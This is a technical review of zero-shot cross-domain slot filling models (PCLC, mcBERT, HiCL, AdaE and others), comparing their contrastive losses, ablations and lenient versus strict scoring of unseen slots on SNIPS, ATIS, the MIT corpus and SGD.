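Later papers did test training with gradient noise on noisy requests. *Towards Robust and Generalizable Training* (Liu, Wang et al., 2023) compared it with other defences, and *Noise-BERT* (Zhao, Dong et al., 2024) reused the loss $L_{adv}$ as one part of a larger system. Both used ordinary supervised taggers, so their results do not show how CZSL-Adv would handle a noisy request in an unseen domain.

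### The noise as data augmentation

He and colleagues also suggested that the noise works as a form of data augmentation, which fits their results better than the claim about noisy input. Each training request supplies a second example with the same labels at a nearby point, and that point moves as the model learns. The penalty on steepness encourages the model to treat similar embeddings alike. A request in a new domain is likely to contain words that are absent from the training data but have embeddings close to those of familiar words, so a smoother model should be more likely to label them correctly.

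Adding noise to the contrastive model gained 1.86 points with no target examples and 0.93 points with 50. The smaller gain with 50 is consistent with artificial examples mattering less when relevant real ones are available.

Miyato and colleagues found a possible mechanism in the embeddings. In an ordinary film-review model, "bad" was the third-nearest neighbour of "good", because the two words occur in similar sentences. After training with gradient noise, it fell to nineteenth. Words such as "album" and "artist" also occur in similar sentences, and CZSL-Adv builds its slot descriptions from the same embeddings as its requests. Noise might help it distinguish such slot types, though He and colleagues did not examine the embeddings.

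The strongest independent support comes from Volpi and colleagues, who used data from one domain to prepare a model for unknown ones. They alternated between training the model and creating examples that raised its loss, and kept those examples in the training data permanently. They measured the size of each change in the network's last hidden layer, so an image could change visibly as long as the network still represented it similarly. The model became better at recognizing digits from unfamiliar sources and labelling street scenes in unfamiliar seasons and weather. Their analysis showed that, for small changes, the method approximately adds a penalty on the squared length of the gradient, much like the steepness penalty in $L_{adv}$.

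The parallel with these image experiments is limited because their categories stayed the same across domains. A handwritten seven and a seven on a house number look different but have the same label. The equivalent in slot filling is a seen slot in unfamiliar sentences. The model has had no examples of an unseen slot, and perturbed copies of source requests do not provide any.

On requests with at least one unseen slot, CZSL-Adv scored 36.35, compared with 34.09 for Coach with template regularization, but such requests often contain seen slots too. Wang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Bridge to Target Domain by Prototypical Contrastive Learning and Label Confusion*, scored slots individually and concluded that most of earlier models' performance came from seen slots. They did not publish this breakdown for CZSL-Adv, so it is unclear how much of its gain comes from unseen slots.

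It is also unclear whether the noise has to follow the gradient. On film reviews, Miyato and colleagues reduced the error rate from 7.39% to 7.20% with random noise and to 6.21% with gradient noise, so the direction accounted for most of the benefit. But when Yan and colleagues tested BERT on open-vocabulary slots, random noise produced most of the gain. The experiments by He and colleagues did not include random noise, a form of augmentation that would have taken less computation because it requires no gradient.

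## Later contrastive methods for slots absent from training

CZSL-Adv takes its slot prototypes directly from the embeddings of slot names. Wang and colleagues argued in 2021 that models built this way choose almost at random among unseen slots. The name embeddings lie close together in no useful order, and a model cannot learn which values belong near which prototype without training examples from the target domain. Their model, PCLC (prototypical contrastive learning with label confusion), therefore moves the prototypes during training.

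Three later models apply contrastive losses at other levels. *mcBERT* (Heo, Lee and Lee, 2022) compares a request with altered copies of itself. *HierarchicalContrast* (Zhang and Zhang, 2023) introduces a model called HiCL, which compares individual words. *Adaptive End-to-End Metric Learning for Zero-Shot Cross-Domain Slot Filling* (Shi, Wu and Shao) introduces a model that later work calls AdaE, which compares only words inside slots. The table gives average slot F1 in the standard zero-shot test on SNIPS.

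| Model | What the loss compares | Encoder | Full model | Without contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCLC | a slot value with slot prototypes | LSTM | 42.82 | 37.05 |
| mcBERT | a request with altered copies | BERT | 69.84 | 66.21 |
| HiCL | a word with other words | BERT | 55.95 | not reported |
| AdaE | a slot word with other slot words | BERT | 49.67 | 49.03 |

The two scores in each row can be compared with each other but not with scores in other rows. For instance, mcBERT scored 52.39 instead of 69.84 when Zhang and Zhang re-implemented it.

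### PCLC: moving the slot prototypes

PCLC keeps Coach's two steps and its LSTM encoder. A small additional network turns each slot name's embedding into a prototype, and training adjusts that network. For a slot value with vector $r$ and correct type $y$, the contrastive loss is

$$L_{pc} = -\log \frac{\exp(r \cdot z^y / \tau)}{\sum_{c} \exp(r \cdot z^c / \tau)},$$

where $z^c$ is the prototype of slot type $c$ and $\tau$, the temperature, controls how strongly differences in score count. Suppose a value scores 2 with its own prototype and 1 and 0 with two others. With $\tau = 1$, the fraction is 0.67 and the loss is 0.41. With $\tau = 0.5$, the same scores give 0.87 and 0.14. The margin loss in CZSL-Adv stops at zero once a wrong template is far enough away, but this loss always rewards a little more separation.

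No training value belongs to an unseen slot, so this loss cannot pull any value towards an unseen slot's prototype. Label confusion addresses this by giving part of each training label to the slots of the target domain. The model computes the cosine similarity $s^j$ between the prototype of the correct source slot and the prototype of each target slot $j$. It divides these similarities by their sum to get a distribution $D_{tgt}$, and then joins the two parts into one label:

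$$D = \big[\,\lambda \cdot \mathrm{onehot}(y),\; (1-\lambda) \cdot D_{tgt}\,\big].$$

In this simplified example, the target domain is PlayMusic and one training request is "Add Diamonds to my roadtrip playlist", with "Diamonds" labelled as an entity name. PlayMusic has only three slots here, with made-up similarities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2.

| | entity name | track | album | service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
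| Similarity to "entity name" | | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Divided by their sum (1.6) | | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| Training label with $\lambda = 0.6$ | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

A second loss, $L_{kl}$, measures the divergence between this label and the model's softmax over all the prototypes, and the total loss is $L_{pc} + \alpha L_{kl}$. To match the label exactly, the model would have to score "Diamonds" higher with "track" than with "service" by $\ln 4$, or about 1.4. So the model learns to place a song title nearer to "track" than to "service" without any labelled example of a track.

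Wang and colleagues got the best F1 with $\lambda = 0.6$. They found that low values make the predictions too random. A value of 1 would restore the ordinary label.

Label confusion needs the names of the target domain's slots during training. PCLC still counts as zero-shot, but a developer has to know the new slots in advance and retrain for each new domain. The Concept Tagger and Coach require neither. PCLC's 1.8-point lead over CZSL-Adv was therefore achieved using information that CZSL-Adv did not use.

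The two parts of PCLC work much better together than apart:

| Training | No target examples | 50 target examples |
|---|---|---|
| Coach with template regularization | 37.39 | 75.51 |
| Label confusion only | 37.05 | 78.17 |
| Contrastive loss only | 39.07 | 78.12 |
| Both | 42.82 | 78.62 |

In the zero-shot test, label confusion alone lowered the score by 0.3 points and the contrastive loss alone raised it by 1.7, but together they raised it by 5.4. This may be because label confusion depends on informative similarities between prototypes. If all the prototypes lie close together, "track", "album" and "service" each receive about 0.13 of the label, so the model learns nothing about how they differ. The contrastive loss first spreads the prototypes out. With 50 target examples, real labels show the model how the slots differ, and either part alone does almost as well as both.

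PCLC's 5.4-point gain did not carry over to BERT, a stronger encoder. When Shi and colleagues ran Coach and PCLC with BERT, Coach scored 41.37 but PCLC scored only 29.54, well below its score with an LSTM. Poor settings for BERT could explain some of the drop, but the result makes it doubtful that PCLC's gain would add to the benefit of pre-training.

### mcBERT: comparing a request with altered copies

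mcBERT returns to the one-slot-at-a-time design of the Concept Tagger. BERT reads a slot type and the request together, and a conditional random field then tags the words that belong to that type. Because BERT's attention connects every word with every other, the name "service" can directly affect the vectors for "google music".

For contrastive training, Heo and colleagues make copies of the request in two ways. A template sample replaces the slot value with the name of a slot type, and a synthetic sample replaces it with another value. With "service" as the slot type, the Portsmouth request could produce these copies:

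| Kind | Matching copy | Non-matching copy |
|---|---|---|
| Template | play portsmouth by paul smith on service | play portsmouth by paul smith on album |
| Synthetic | play portsmouth by paul smith on iheart radio | play portsmouth by paul smith on paris |

Each training request gets one matching copy and two non-matching ones, and the kind of sample is random. If $q$ is the vector of the original request, $k_+$ the vector of the matching copy and $K$ the set of all three copies, the losses are

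$$L_{CL} = -\log \frac{e^{\,q \cdot k_+ / \tau}}{\sum_{k \in K} e^{\,q \cdot k / \tau}}, \qquad L = \lambda L_{CL} + (1 - \lambda) L_{BIO},$$

where $L_{BIO}$ is the tagging loss. The best $\lambda$, which here sets the weight of the contrastive loss, was 0.5 with no target examples and 0.1 with 50.

A second BERT, the key encoder, produces the vectors of the copies. It starts from the same weights as the main encoder but follows it slowly. After each step, its weights $\theta_k$ move a thousandth of the way towards the main encoder's weights $\theta_q$:

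$$\theta_k \leftarrow 0.999\,\theta_k + 0.001\,\theta_q.$$

Momentum contrast, a method from image recognition, uses a slowly changing key encoder to give the main encoder a steadier target to learn from. After 1,000 steps, the key encoder's original weights still make up about 37% of its current ones. The key encoder is not used after training.

Heo and colleagues removed parts of the method, both with pre-trained BERT and with the same network trained from scratch:

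| Version | Pre-trained BERT | From scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 69.84 | 35.25 |
| Ordinary updates instead of momentum | 68.45 | 33.99 |
| No contrastive loss | 66.21 | 35.92 |

Pre-training matters far more than anything else in this table. Without the contrastive loss, mcBERT still scored 25 points above CZSL-Adv, so most of its lead comes from a pre-trained encoder that reads the slot name and the request together. The contrastive loss added 3.6 points to the pre-trained model, and momentum accounts for 1.4 of them. When the model was trained from scratch, the loss lowered F1 slightly, which Heo and colleagues suspected was because SNIPS has too little data to train both encoders.

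The choice of copies made a modest difference. Template samples alone scored 67.05 and synthetic samples alone scored 68.51, both below the random mixture. With 50 target examples, the whole contrastive method raised the score by only half a point, from 88.62 to 89.13.

The re-implementation by Zhang and Zhang scored 17 points lower than the original, a gap almost five times as large as the effect of the contrastive loss. One possible cause is how each evaluation handled slots that a request lacks. Zhang and Zhang query their models about every slot type in the domain, so a model loses precision whenever it predicts a slot that is absent from the request. Querying only the slots present in the request would make the test much easier, and Heo and colleagues do not specify which slot types they queried.

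Querying one slot at a time also brings back the multiple prediction problem. In Zhang and Zhang's tests, mcBERT labelled "french horn sonning eye" as a restaurant name, a facility and a point of interest all at once.

### HiCL: words as distributions

HiCL gives BERT the target slot type, a list of the other types, and the request. The list is meant to discourage conflicting labels, and HiCL labelled the French Horn only as a restaurant name. But the model predicts each type separately, so conflicts remain possible.

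Its contrastive losses compare words across a training batch, treating two words as a match if they have the same label. The coarse loss uses the slot type as the label, so "paul" and "smith" match because both are part of an artist's name. The fine loss uses the full BIO tag, so "paul" (B-artist) matches the first word of an artist's name in another request but not "smith" (I-artist). Zhang and Zhang reason that slot types are easier to learn than individual tags and can guide the harder task. Their training procedure adds both losses to the tagging loss and updates the model on the sum, although they describe the losses as successive steps.

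HiCL represents each word as a Gaussian distribution instead of a single point. Two small networks convert BERT's vector for a word into a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$ in each of 100 dimensions. The mean gives the word's position, and the variance can express how uncertain that position is or how wide a range of meanings it covers. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from word $u$ to word $v$ is

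$$D(u \,\|\, v) = \frac{1}{2} \sum_i \left[ \frac{(\mu_{u,i} - \mu_{v,i})^2}{\sigma_{v,i}^2} + \ln \frac{\sigma_{v,i}^2}{\sigma_{u,i}^2} + \frac{\sigma_{u,i}^2}{\sigma_{v,i}^2} - 1 \right].$$

The first term is the squared distance between the means, divided by the variance of $v$. The other terms measure the difference in width. In one dimension, two words whose means are 1 apart have a divergence of 0.5 if both variances are 1, but only 0.125 if both are 4, because the wider distributions overlap more. With every variance fixed at 1, the formula reduces to half the squared distance between the two means.

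The divergence depends on direction. Let $u$ have mean 0 and variance 1, and $v$ mean 1 and variance 4. Then $D(u \,\|\, v)$ is 0.44, because the wide distribution covers most of the narrow one, while $D(v \,\|\, u)$ is 1.31. HiCL averages the two directions to get a symmetric distance $s(u, v)$, here 0.875. For a word $u$ with $n_u$ matches in the batch, each contrastive loss is

$$L^u = -\frac{1}{n_u} \sum_{j} \log \frac{\exp(-s(u,j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \ne u} \exp(-s(u,k)/\tau)},$$

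where $j$ runs over the matches and $k$ over all the other words. The loss falls as matching words come closer together than non-matching ones.

Zhang and Zhang tested the effect of Gaussian distributions by replacing them with ordinary vectors. On unseen slots, the Gaussians scored 1.2 points higher than vectors compared by Euclidean distance and 2.9 points higher than vectors compared by cosine similarity. On seen slots, the advantages were 4.4 and 0.6 points.

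Removing one contrastive loss at a time gave these average F1 scores on SNIPS, ATIS and the MIT corpus, a collection of queries about films and restaurants:

| Data set | Both losses | Without coarse loss | Without fine loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIPS | 55.95 | 54.69 | 53.78 |
| ATIS | 84.40 | 81.19 | 84.62 |
| MIT corpus | 68.05 | 63.11 | 66.39 |

The coarse loss helped on all three datasets, but on ATIS the model did slightly better without the fine loss. Zhang and Zhang did not report a model with neither loss, so it is unknown how much contrastive learning contributes in total. The encoder matters more than either loss. With an LSTM, HiCL scored 41.68 on SNIPS, 14 points below the BERT version and about one point below PCLC.

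### AdaE: slot labels that depend on the request

In AdaE, Shi and colleagues place the names of all the slot types before the request and encode them together with BERT, so each label's vector adapts to the request. AdaE can also handle every slot type in a single pass, but the input becomes long when a domain has many slots.

A boundary module, consisting of an LSTM and a conditional random field, finds the slots. At the same time, a typing module compares the words with the labels. For a slot word with vector $u_i$ and correct label vector $v_y$, the basic typing loss is

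$$-\log \frac{\exp\langle u_i, v_y \rangle}{\sum_j \exp\langle u_i, v_j \rangle},$$

where $\langle \cdot, \cdot \rangle$ is cosine similarity. Shi and colleagues compute this loss twice, first holding the labels fixed so that only the words move, and then holding the words fixed so that only the labels move. They present this as a way to let labels guide the words while also improving the labels. By the chain rule, however, the two gradients add up to the gradient of the basic loss with nothing held fixed, so the split does not change how the model learns.

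The contrastive loss compares slot words within a batch and ignores words outside slots. If $P^+$ is the set of pairs with the same slot type and $P$ the set of all pairs, then

$$L_{ctr} = -\log \frac{\frac{1}{|P^+|} \sum_{(i,j) \in P^+} \exp(d(s_i, s_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{(i,j) \in P} \exp(d(s_i, s_j)/\tau)},$$

where $s_i$ is a further transformation of word $i$'s vector and $d$ is cosine similarity. Shi and colleagues chose points over Gaussians because they wanted training to converge reliably and doubted that word vectors follow a normal distribution. The total loss is the plain sum of the boundary, typing and contrastive losses.

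The contrastive loss raised average F1 by only 0.6 points, from 49.03 to 49.67. Adaptive labels contributed more. In the model without contrastive loss, blocking attention between labels and request in both directions lowered F1 to 47.25. Blocking it in only one direction lowered F1 more, to about 45.3, and blocking attention among the labels gave 45.24. Shi and colleagues suggest that a label's vector becomes less distinctive when it is computed without attention to the other labels.

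The contrastive loss helped most with a little target data, adding 4.7 points with 20 labelled target utterances and 1.0 with 50. In mcBERT, however, contrastive training helped most with no target data, so there is no general rule about when it helps.

Shi and colleagues also described a case where the loss may do harm. In requests about film screenings, "theatre" alone is a type of location, but "theatres" in "star theatres" is part of a name. The loss pushes the two uses apart although the words are nearly the same, which could confuse the model.

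AdaE's clearest advantage is speed. It processed the BookRestaurant test requests in 4.1 seconds, compared with 76.6 seconds for PCLC with BERT and 29.2 seconds for a question-answering model that handles each slot separately.

### What these papers mean by "robust"

Wang and colleagues claim that PCLC adapts better to new domains but do not call it robust. The other three papers use the word to describe transfer. Heo and colleagues set out to build a "robust zero-shot slot filling model" and measure success by F1 in held-out domains. Zhang and Zhang describe HiCL as more robust on unseen slots, and Shi and colleagues refer to robustness in domain adaptation. *Robust Multi-Prototypes Aware Integration for Zero-Shot Cross-Domain Slot Filling* (2024) applies the word to prototypes. It argues that prototypes built from descriptions alone are fragile and adds others based on slot values.

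None of the four contrastive models was tested on typos, fillers, paraphrases or speech recognition errors in these experiments, so their reported gains are evidence only of transfer.

Some of the training methods resemble perturbations. mcBERT creates matching synthetic samples by replacing one slot value with another of the same type, much like the slot-value replacement in LAUG. This might help with unfamiliar names, but it leaves the wording around the slot unchanged, and slot taggers are especially sensitive to changes in that wording. HiCL's variances could in principle represent uncertainty about a misspelled word, but Zhang and Zhang did not test this.

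Zhao and colleagues also included a contrastive loss in Noise-BERT, to improve its representations of slot values and labels in noisy requests. They tested the model on altered input but not on unseen domains.

### From contrastive losses to language models

More recent papers have looked for other sources of information about unseen slots. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Slot Dependency Modeling for Cross-domain Slot Filling* that earlier methods overlook dependencies between the slot types in a request. For example, a request that names a track is likely to name an artist too. Hacioglu and colleagues improved the training data, architecture and training strategy of speech language models to handle unseen slot labels.

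*Synergistic Augmentation* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) keeps AdaE but uses it to assist a large language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. The language model first generates about 2,000 labelled requests for the target domain. AdaE, trained on the source domains, then checks the labels, and the system discards examples whose labels receive low confidence. For each test request, the language model receives five of the remaining examples and AdaE's predictions, each prediction marked as high or low confidence, and produces the final answer.

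This raised average F1 on SNIPS to 68.54, compared with 49.67 for AdaE alone and 53.91 for the language model without examples or assistance. Most of the improvement came from the invented examples, which brought the language model to 62.97 before AdaE filtered them. Filtering raised this to 66.15, and AdaE's predictions added the last 2.4 points. Like PCLC, the method needs the target domain's slot names in advance, but the language model needs no further training.

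## Scores across domains, for seen and unseen slots

The average F1 in a new domain combines slots that a model has learned from its source domains with slots it has seen no examples of. Papers on zero-shot slot filling usually score the two groups separately, but they do not all count the same things. Some ways of counting can make a model that recognises almost no unseen slots look fairly capable.

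### Two ways to score unseen slots

Liu and colleagues' paper on Coach introduced a method that sorts whole utterances. Any utterance with at least one unseen slot goes into the "unseen" group, and the group's F1 covers every slot in those utterances, including the seen ones. Wang and colleagues warned that this may bias the result and scored individual slots instead. Coach with template regularization has an unseen F1 of 34.09 under the utterance method and 9.31 under the slot method.

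Zhang and Zhang illustrate the problem with the request "will it be colder in connorville". When GetWeather is the target domain, "colder" fills an unseen slot, condition temperature, while "connorville" fills a seen one, city. Suppose a model finds the city and misses the temperature:

| Count | True slots | Predicted slots | Correct predictions | "Unseen" F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient (all slots in the utterance) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
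| Strict (unseen slots only) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the lenient method, precision is 1 and recall is 0.5, so the model gets an "unseen" F1 of 0.67 without recognising any unseen slot. The effect is largest in RateBook. Every request in that domain contains at least one unseen slot, so the lenient method puts the whole domain in the unseen group, although Zhang and Zhang counted 3,112 seen slots and 7,780 unseen ones.

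The choice of count can also change which model scores higher. The Robust Zero-shot Tagger, which uses sample slot values, scores higher than the older Concept Tagger on the lenient count (28.28 vs. 27.10) but lower on the strict one (2.19 vs. 3.38).

He and colleagues reported only a lenient unseen score for CZSL-Adv, and Wang and colleagues did not rescore the model. That score was 36.35, which is 2.3 points higher than Coach with template regularization. On utterances with only seen slots, CZSL-Adv scored 3.5 points higher than Coach, so better recognition of seen slots could account for its whole lead in the "unseen" group.

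### Strict scores for PCLC and earlier models

Wang and colleagues published these strict scores on SNIPS, averaged over the target domains:

| Model | Unseen, no target examples | Unseen, 50 examples | Seen, no target examples | Seen, 50 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Tagger | 3.38 | 52.65 | 37.23 | 65.66 |
| Robust Zero-shot Tagger | 2.19 | 50.28 | 40.99 | 61.63 |
| Coach with template regularization | 9.31 | 68.59 | 46.22 | 74.55 |
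| PCLC, label confusion only | 9.15 | 75.09 | 48.65 | 79.60 |
| PCLC, contrastive loss only | 10.71 | 74.78 | 49.08 | 79.44 |
| PCLC | 17.38 | 76.64 | 51.68 | 78.99 |

PCLC, which adjusts the slot prototypes during training, nearly doubled Coach's score on unseen slots. Neither of its two parts improved this score much on its own. The improvement varied by domain, and in AddToPlaylist PCLC scored lower than Coach on unseen slots, with an F1 of 2.57 against 7.94.

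Even for PCLC, the gap between seen and unseen slots was 34 points, but it shrank to about two with 50 labelled utterances from the target domain. Most of the difficulty with unseen slots therefore comes from having no examples of them.

### Separate questions for each slot type

HiCL, which compares words across requests during training, labels one slot type at a time. Zhang and Zhang use this to test seen and unseen types separately. They argue that models that label every slot in one pass cannot be tested this way. This claim seems too strong, because such a model's predictions can be sorted by type afterwards.

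They also used their procedure to rescore two earlier models, mcBERT and LEONA. mcBERT compares requests with altered copies. LEONA, from *Linguistically-Enriched and Context-Aware Zero-shot Slot Filling* (Siddique, Jamour and Hristidis, 2021), combines three kinds of information about each word: its part of speech, whether a separate tagger marks it as part of a name, and its vector from ELMo, a pre-trained language model older than BERT. Like Coach, LEONA first predicts plain BIO tags without slot types, but it treats them as hints. An attention layer then compares each word with a slot description, and a final layer uses the comparison and the hints to tag that slot. A weak first step does less damage than in Coach because LEONA can still find a slot that the first step missed.

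The table gives strict SNIPS scores from Zhang and Zhang. TOD-BERT is a version of BERT with further pre-training on dialogues.

| Model | Encoder | Unseen | Seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiCL | LSTM | 17.10 | 50.38 |
| LEONA | ELMo | 13.67 | 55.13 |
| HiCL | ELMo | 18.84 | 56.43 |
| TOD-BERT | TOD-BERT | 16.89 | 61.09 |
| mcBERT | BERT | 19.61 | 69.61 |
| HiCL | BERT | 29.71 | 68.94 |
| HiCL without coarse loss | BERT | 25.10 | 71.41 |
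| HiCL without fine loss | BERT | 25.70 | 67.90 |

Siddique and colleagues reported an unseen F1 of 40.06 for LEONA on SNIPS. *Adaptive End-to-End Metric Learning for Zero-Shot Cross-Domain Slot Filling*, the paper on AdaE, lists the same figure as an utterance-level score. It gives LEONA 12.32 for unseen slots alone, close to the 13.67 in the table.

Zhang and Zhang list PCLC's published scores beside their own, but the two sets should not be ranked together because they come from different procedures, which can treat the same mistake differently. If a one-pass model labels "colder" as a city, it misses an unseen slot and adds a false seen one. A model that answers a separate question for each slot type can label "colder" as both a city and a condition temperature, which earns full credit for the unseen slot and loses points only on the seen one.

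The closest comparison between the two papers doesn't settle which model is better on unseen slots. With an LSTM, HiCL scored 17.10, just below PCLC's published average of 17.38. But PCLC's scores for the six domains with unseen slots average 16.55, which would put HiCL ahead.

### The encoder and the contrastive loss

Replacing HiCL's LSTM with BERT raised its F1 by 18.6 points on seen slots and 12.6 on unseen ones. The contrastive losses had a smaller effect, mostly on unseen slots. Removing the coarse loss, which groups words by slot type, lowered unseen F1 by 4.6 points but raised seen F1 by 2.5. Removing the fine loss, which groups them by full BIO tag, lowered unseen F1 by 4.0 points and seen F1 by 1.0. The overall average fell by only one or two points in each case, so it shows little of the benefit on unseen slots.

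A strong encoder does not guarantee good results on unseen slots. TOD-BERT scored 11 points higher than HiCL with an LSTM on seen slots, but about the same on unseen slots. mcBERT has the same encoder as HiCL and its own contrastive loss, but scored 10 points lower on unseen slots. In weather requests, both models recognised "warmer" and "hotter" as temperatures, but mcBERT missed "freezing" and "temperate". HiCL also takes a list of the other slot types as input, so its lead over mcBERT is not due to the contrastive loss alone.

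More than half of LEONA's lead over Coach on SNIPS came from its pre-trained features. LEONA scored 43.9 with these features and 40.1 without them, while Coach scored 37.4.

The evidence for AdaE's contrastive loss is harder to interpret. Shi and colleagues report that it raised strict unseen F1 from 14.57 to 21.23. When whole utterances were scored, it added 5.8 points for those with unseen slots and 1.6 for those without. Yet the average over all utterances rose by only 0.6 points, and no domain gained more than 2.5. These figures are hard to reconcile unless they come from different runs or ways of averaging.

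### Question answering and generative prompting

RCSF, a model by Yu and colleagues, treats slot filling as reading comprehension. The request is the passage, each slot type becomes a question, and the model marks the answer. For the Portsmouth request, the answer to a question about the artist should be "paul smith". RCSF averaged 55.76 on SNIPS, almost the same as HiCL's 55.95. But according to Li and colleagues, RCSF uses the large version of BERT and was also trained on SQuAD 2.0, a collection of reading-comprehension questions. HiCL uses the smaller base version and had no such training.

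Li and colleagues also pose a question for each slot type, but their model, based on the language model T5, writes the answer as text. It takes a simple question ("what is the artist?"), the names of all slot types in all domains, and the request. It outputs the slot value, or "none" if the request has no such slot. If two questions produce the same value, the system keeps the answer with the higher probability.

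Before this main task, the model trains on the reverse task, called inverse prompting, in which it is given "paul smith" and must write "artist". This teaches it to distinguish slot types. Removing this step lowered average F1 from 57.8 to 54.7, and removing the list of slot names lowered it to 55.5. The list covers all domains, so training apparently includes the target domain's slot names, which PCLC also uses.

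Prefix-tuning, which keeps T5's weights fixed and trains only a small set of added vectors, also scored higher than training all the weights. T5-base scored 57.82 with prefix-tuning and 53.99 with full training, while T5-large scored 61.07 and 58.82. A likely reason is that full training on six domains overwrites some of the general knowledge that helps with a seventh.

On the strict count, generative prompting with the base version of T5 scored 39.65 on unseen slots, compared with 26.21 for RCSF, but only 66.49 on seen slots, compared with 75.96 for RCSF. With about 500 examples from each source domain, a quarter of the usual number, generative prompting still scored 48.2, while RCSF fell to 17.2.

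Li and colleagues also claim better "robustness", meaning tolerance of changes to the question template. Deleting one to three words from "what is the" at test time lowered their model's score by 4.2 points on average and RCSF's by 15.6. A developer writes these templates and can keep them fixed, so this test is weak evidence of how either model handles a user's typos or rewordings.

### The seven SNIPS domains

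The next table shows how much the results vary between target domains. The second column gives the share of each domain's slot types that are unseen. The generative model is the base version of T5 with prefix-tuning. The last two columns give HiCL's scores separately for seen and unseen slot types.

| Target domain | Unseen types | PCLC | RCSF | Generative prompting | HiCL with BERT | HiCL, seen | HiCL, unseen |
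|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AddToPlaylist | 40% | 59.24 | 68.70 | 59.34 | 54.35 | 77.91 | 18.89 |
| BookRestaurant | 57% | 41.36 | 63.49 | 63.77 | 61.06 | 81.73 | 38.09 |
| GetWeather | 44% | 54.21 | 65.36 | 64.20 | 77.91 | 90.32 | 31.17 |
| PlayMusic | 55% | 34.95 | 53.51 | 56.78 | 43.65 | 58.81 | 21.09 |
| RateBook | 71% | 29.31 | 36.51 | 38.88 | 36.97 | 55.96 | 26.85 |
| SearchCreativeWork | 0% | 53.51 | 69.22 | 71.96 | 73.22 | 73.22 | none |
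| FindScreeningEvent | 57% | 27.17 | 33.54 | 49.83 | 44.47 | 44.65 | 42.15 |
| Average | | 42.82 | 55.76 | 57.82 | 55.95 | 68.94 | 29.71 |

HiCL's scores range from 36.97 on RateBook to 77.91 on GetWeather. Its average is close to RCSF's, but the two differ widely on individual domains, so the averages would give a developer little help in choosing between them. HiCL was more than ten points ahead on GetWeather and FindScreeningEvent, while RCSF was 14 points ahead on AddToPlaylist and ten ahead on PlayMusic.

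The share of unseen slot types explains only part of this variation. RateBook has the highest share and HiCL's lowest score. GetWeather also has many unseen types, but HiCL did very well on its seen slots, such as cities and times. In FindScreeningEvent, the main problem is the seen slots, on which HiCL scored hardly better than on the unseen ones. Siddique and colleagues, whose model also did worst on RateBook and FindScreeningEvent, blame uninformative slot names such as "object name" and "object type".

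Models can confuse similar slots in the BookRestaurant domain. In "book a manadonese restaurant", "manadonese" is a cuisine, but Shi and colleagues note that a model can easily mislabel it as a country because such a short request offers few clues. In a request for "indian food at a highly rated pub for 1 for 02:22 pm", mcBERT labelled "indian" as a country. HiCL correctly labelled it as a cuisine but included the party size, "1", in the time.

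### ATIS, the MIT corpus and SGD

Zhang and Zhang repeated their tests on three other collections. They split ATIS by intent, so its "domains" are different kinds of question about air travel. The MIT corpus has one domain on films and one on restaurants. They used four of the 16 domains in SGD (Schema-Guided Dialogue): buses, events, homes and rental cars. With all 16, almost every slot type in a held-out domain would have occurred in one of the others.

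| Data set | TOD-BERT, all slots | mcBERT, all slots | HiCL, all slots | TOD-BERT, unseen | mcBERT, unseen | HiCL, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATIS | 75.42 | 83.13 | 84.40 | 12.80 | 27.56 | 38.32 |
| MIT corpus | 59.90 | 66.94 | 68.05 | 0.90 | 5.71 | 10.12 |
| SGD | 56.20 | 54.52 | 54.70 | 39.70 | 36.18 | 37.75 |

Overall scores on ATIS are high because its intents have much in common. Three of the six targets contain no unseen slots. For the other three, HiCL's unseen F1 was 17.65 for abbreviations, 12.12 for flights and 85.18 for ground services, so the average of 38.32 comes mostly from ground services.

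HiCL had no clear advantage on SGD. TOD-BERT did better on both seen and unseen slots, but its pre-training data included SGD. When Zhang and Zhang used TOD-BERT as HiCL's encoder, unseen F1 rose to 48.88, nine points above TOD-BERT alone, and overall F1 rose to 56.60. The domain scores behind this average also vary widely, from 22.02 for buses to 90.47 for homes. On buses, HiCL did worse on unseen slots than either of the other models.

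Siddique and colleagues trained on far more of SGD and reported an average F1 of 75.1 for LEONA, compared with 63.6 for Coach. This does not show that LEONA is better than HiCL on SGD, because LEONA was trained on many more source domains for each held-out domain, and many of the slots had close counterparts there, such as "restaurant name" and "hotel name".

### One source domain or several

Zhang and Zhang conclude that varied training domains are critical for recognising unseen slots. HiCL's F1 on such slots averaged 38.97 on SNIPS, ATIS and SGD, where it was trained on several source domains, but only 10.12 on the MIT corpus, where it was trained on one.

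These tests differ in more than the number of source domains. The 38.97 average includes the SGD result with TOD-BERT, which was pre-trained on SGD text. With ordinary BERT throughout, the average would be 35.26. The 10.12 comes from a single target, restaurants, because Zhang and Zhang list no unseen slots for the film domain. That is surprising for a model trained only on restaurant queries. The data sets also differ in their slot types, wording and annotation.

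BookRestaurant in SNIPS is a closer comparison because it covers a similar topic. After training on six source domains, HiCL scored 38.09 on BookRestaurant's unseen slots. A shortage of training text is unlikely to explain the low MIT score, since the MIT corpus yields about 13 times as many question-and-request pairs as SNIPS. Differences in slot names and annotation could still account for some of the gap.

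Siddique and colleagues provide better evidence by varying the number of source domains within one data set. They trained LEONA on a random quarter, half or three quarters of the SNIPS intents, tested it on the rest, and averaged five runs. Overall F1 rose from 17.1 to 29.0 and then 42.2 on SNIPS, and from 71.8 to 79.3 and then 83.2 on SGD. More source domains also meant more training text and fewer unseen slots in the test, so variety alone may not explain the whole increase.

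Scores depend on how similar the training domains are to the target domain, as well as on how many there are. In the MultiWOZ dialogues, LEONA scored 82.2 on requests to find a hotel, after training that included requests to book hotels and find restaurants. It scored 38.3 on requests to find attractions, which had no close counterpart in its training.

### From one data set to another

The hardest transfer tests train a model on one data set and test it on another, so the domains, annotation and request style all change. The table shows slot F1 for transfer between ATIS and SNIPS. The first three rows come from Shi and colleagues and the last three from *HiCoLoRA*.

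| Model | ATIS to SNIPS | SNIPS to ATIS |
|---|---|---|
| Coach | 9.8 | 14.4 |
| LEONA | 14.4 | 20.8 |
| AdaE | 16.6 | 27.0 |
| Standard LoRA | 38.7 | 43.2 |
| DualLoRA | 40.2 | 45.8 |
| HiCoLoRA | 43.5 | 49.3 |

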